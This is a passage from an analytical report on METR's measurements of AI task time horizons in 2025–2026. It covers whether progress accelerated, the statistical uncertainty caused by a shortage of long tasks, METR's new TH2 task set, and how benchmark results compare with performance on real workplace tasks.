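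The earlier period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so this would be a further speed-up in addition to the one in 2024. The index isn't measured in units of human time, so the speed-up can't be converted directly into a time-horizon doubling time.

Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

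The published scores have also led people to disagree about whether progress has sped up or only jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors or made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is much larger. According to Bot Mutiny, however, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

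In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that a single jump could fit the data from the public models alone, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fit the data well. On that reading, growth did speed up, but by less than METR's figure of 1.9 times.

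The blogger nostalgebraist explains this differently in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, arguing that the overall ECI frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models did, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025. On this account, each company's pace roughly doubled once, and the frontier never reached four times its original pace. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. METR instead guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

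## What happens to the estimate when long tasks run out

METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if the model fails a fair share of the longest tasks. By early 2026 the best models were solving most of them at least some of the time. The estimates are therefore least certain for the newest models, which are the ones that show whether the trend line has become steeper.

### How a few tasks decide the horizon

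Suppose, for simplicity, that the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 all take exactly eight hours and that a model passes 20. On METR's logistic curve, with the earlier example's slope of b = 0.6, the model's horizon is 16 hours. Three more passes would raise it to 27 hours, and three fewer would lower it to 10.

The estimate's margin of error is wider above than below because METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours. METR therefore has no failures on 60-hour tasks that could rule out a 60-hour horizon.

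Only more long tasks would narrow the interval much; running the model again on the same tasks adds little. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, a model would pass every run or fail every run on about 60% of tasks. In METR's data this happens on 83% of tasks, so another run mostly repeats the earlier results.

METR's January 2026 revision added long tasks and narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but the improvement lasted only about a week. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February, and the upper limit of its interval was 66 hours, which is 5.5 times METR's estimate of about 12 hours and more than twice the length of the longest task. Cotra reports that the set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it also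 added a warning about measurements above 16 hours, which reflects the same shortage of long tasks.

With so few failures on long tasks, a model's results on very short tasks also affect the estimate. A model with b = 0.6 and a 12-hour horizon should fail a one-minute task about once in 300 attempts. If it fails once in 50, perhaps through carelessness, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and can cross 50% at a much longer task length. METR found that its logistic curve tends to be too flat. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

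METR also estimated the horizons without the public tasks, about 15% of the set, which developers could have used in training. This made little difference to most models' 50% horizons, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40% because the model had scored high on the seven RE-Bench problems. METR thinks those scores are legitimate, but a few tasks can still change a model's estimate substantially.

Developers could also train on material similar to the private tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell, and that the topic of each was public. A developer could raise its models' measured horizon by improving them on those topics, even unintentionally. If developers did more of this once METR's chart became well known, some of the growth after March 2025 would be specific to METR's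 test. METR's check on public tasks does not rule this out, because the topics of private tasks can be public too. One reply to the post argued that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets. That supports the long-run trend well, but it is less useful for judging whether the pace changed in 2025.

### What this does to the slope

The table gives an illustrative doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 346 days later. Each row uses a different time horizon for Opus 4.6.

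| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 66 hours (upper limit) | 57 days |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 97 days |
| 7.8 hours (35% lower, the largest cut from another curve) | 117 days |
| 7.2 hours (without public tasks) | 121 days |
| 5.3 hours (lower limit) | 144 days |

Even the lowest value gives a doubling time of less than five months. The doubling time returns to seven months only if METR also underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that model's horizon was 106 minutes, its upper limit, and Opus 4.6's was 5.3 hours, the doubling time is 218 days. This combination is unlikely, since errors in different models' estimates tend to go in the same direction. So the shortage of long tasks leaves a lot of doubt about whether the recent doubling time is two months or five, but much less about whether it is shorter than seven.

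A line fitted to many models moves less than these comparisons suggest. For example, if seven models are evenly spaced over two years with a doubling time of three months, raising the last model's time horizon from 12 hours to 66 shortens the doubling time to about 2.5 months. Lowering it to 5.3 hours lengthens the doubling time to about 3.3 months. But if the last three or four models all depend on the same few long tasks, their errors will move the line in the same direction.

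Ordinary least squares also gives every model equal weight, so the uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6 counts as much as one METR has measured well. Leaving out every model with a horizon above 16 hours would avoid the worst measurements, but would also remove the strongest recent models and make growth look slower than it was.

### Whether human time is the right scale

More long tasks would not help much if human time were a poor guide to difficulty. METR has said that a more flexible curve would be better than its two-parameter one, and Nguyen and Fithian fitted such curves to 26 models. They used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, and required that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. To test their method, they fitted the curves to four-fifths of 79 task families and predicted results on the rest. Both versions of the method were more accurate than a method close to METR's on all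 12 measures.

Most of the improvement came from models with horizons in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the new method gives little reason to revise the recent horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour was already past the flat stretch, so easy doublings cannot explain the fast growth after that model.

They could still have made growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet look too fast, but another of Nguyen and Fithian's results makes this less of a worry. Their method also gives each model an ability score, based on which tasks it passes and how hard those tasks are for AI. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do.

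METR's method fits a straight line through the flat stretch instead of following it, which accidentally makes a doubling on METR's chart represent roughly the same gain in ability wherever it occurs. A published horizon of four minutes shouldn't be taken too literally, but a bend in METR's trend is probably a real change in how fast models improve on these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

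Errors in the human times are a separate problem. Moss (2026) warned in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the intervals in that analysis were too narrow because it treated human times as known. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis treated them as uncertain, which widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14% and barely changed the doubling time.

Moss also argued that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Correcting for this would lower the whole trend without changing its slope. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at recent rates the correction would delay each milestone by about a year.

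### The longer tasks of November 2026

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but this takes a lot of human time. If four people each attempted 50 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 8,000 hours, more than three times the human time behind METR's first paper. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* noted that even the incomplete timings for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years. The commenter expected the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length.

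METR published its new set (TH2) on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents the results as part of a wider assessment of skills relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

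A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the TH1.1 estimates for models since 2024 (89 days) and since 2023 (131 days). Faisal does not give a starting year or a confidence interval, so we can't tell from this figure which of the two estimates was closer. It does suggest that the fast growth on TH1.1 was not due only to its few long tasks.

A rough check on the dates gives a similar answer. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings. METR published the new results nine and a half months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the doubling time was at most about five and a half months. This calculation mixes two task sets and relies on the uncertain 12-hour estimate. If Opus 4.6's true time horizon was 7 hours, growth since then was faster, and if it was 30 hours, growth was much slower.

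A 40-hour horizon is also near the top of what Cotra expected in January, when she gave about a one-in-five chance that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would exceed 40 hours. In March, she guessed 100 hours.

The weak point of TH2 is that most of its human times are estimates, as Faisal reports. Experts may misjudge week-long tasks more than five-hour ones, which would distort the slope. At the new rate, going from a five-hour horizon to a 40-hour one takes three doublings, or 10.8 months. If METR's experts were right about the five-hour tasks but put the 40-hour ones at twice their true length, only two of those doublings are real and the true doubling time is 5.4 months. They would have to overestimate the long tasks nearly threefold to bring the doubling time back to seven months. Underestimating them would hide some of the speed-up.

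Even with perfect timings, doublings at this length might not be comparable with earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that the relationship between human time and difficulty is not guaranteed to stay steady beyond the range of the old tasks. The curve relating the two could become flat again, or unusually steep.

Cotra gives a reason why a model's time horizon might rise very quickly with little further gain in ability. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts, and a years-long project almost always does. A model that could complete any 80-hour part and keep good records might therefore be able to handle projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because the people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly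 might itself take two months.

METR tries to avoid the problem by using only tasks that do not split trivially into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But long tasks that can't be split this way are probably rare, which makes it harder to build a large set of them. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would give less credit to tasks that are long only because they involve a lot of work.

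### Whether the pace holds for less tidy work

Most paid work lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole. Lower performance does not necessarily mean slower growth. In METR's comparison of domains, horizons for computer use were far shorter than those for software but grew about as fast.

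In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how its models do on work its employees give them. According to Newsroom America, the models do worse on this work than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to compare 80% horizons on real work with horizons projected from the models' ECI scores. For the same models, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also gives a ratio of 133, but that compares OpenAI's figure with a projection for the best model available on 1 September.

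These ratios concern how capable the models are, not the doubling time. Naam also claims that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly than the METR trend or the 2025 forecast *AI 2027* would predict. If that is right, the recent METR pace does not apply to ordinary research work at OpenAI. But this is four months of data from one company, and employees may give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

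One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI might not be the best measure. This is a serious problem for the growth comparison, because Naam derived the long 80% horizons on the chart from another index rather than from METR measurements. An error in that conversion could make the gap grow even if real work kept pace with METR's trend.

The comparison with *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. Faisal reports that the gap between that forecast and real work has roughly tripled since June. If the gap tripled by October while OpenAI's horizon was still growing, the forecast must have more than tripled in about four months, doubling in under two and a half months. That is faster than METR's 3.6-month doubling time, so the gap is widening partly because the forecast rises so steeply.

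A second objection is that some of the work in the companies' data may be impossible. Suppose no one can do 15% of the tasks. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With b = 0.6, this makes its 80% horizon about five times shorter. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of Naam's ratios. But they could explain slower growth only if their share was rising, because a constant share would shorten every model's horizon by the same factor.

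The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam had little data to test this, and criticises Anthropic for not publishing figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Growth is even harder to measure on work that depends on judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. A test that every model fails cannot show how fast models are improving, for much the same reason as one that every model passes.

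METR had a similar difficulty when it asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of its November update. Its staff did not find any of the designs useful. But Newsroom America reports that they saw newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These grades do not measure how long the work would take a human, so they cannot give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.
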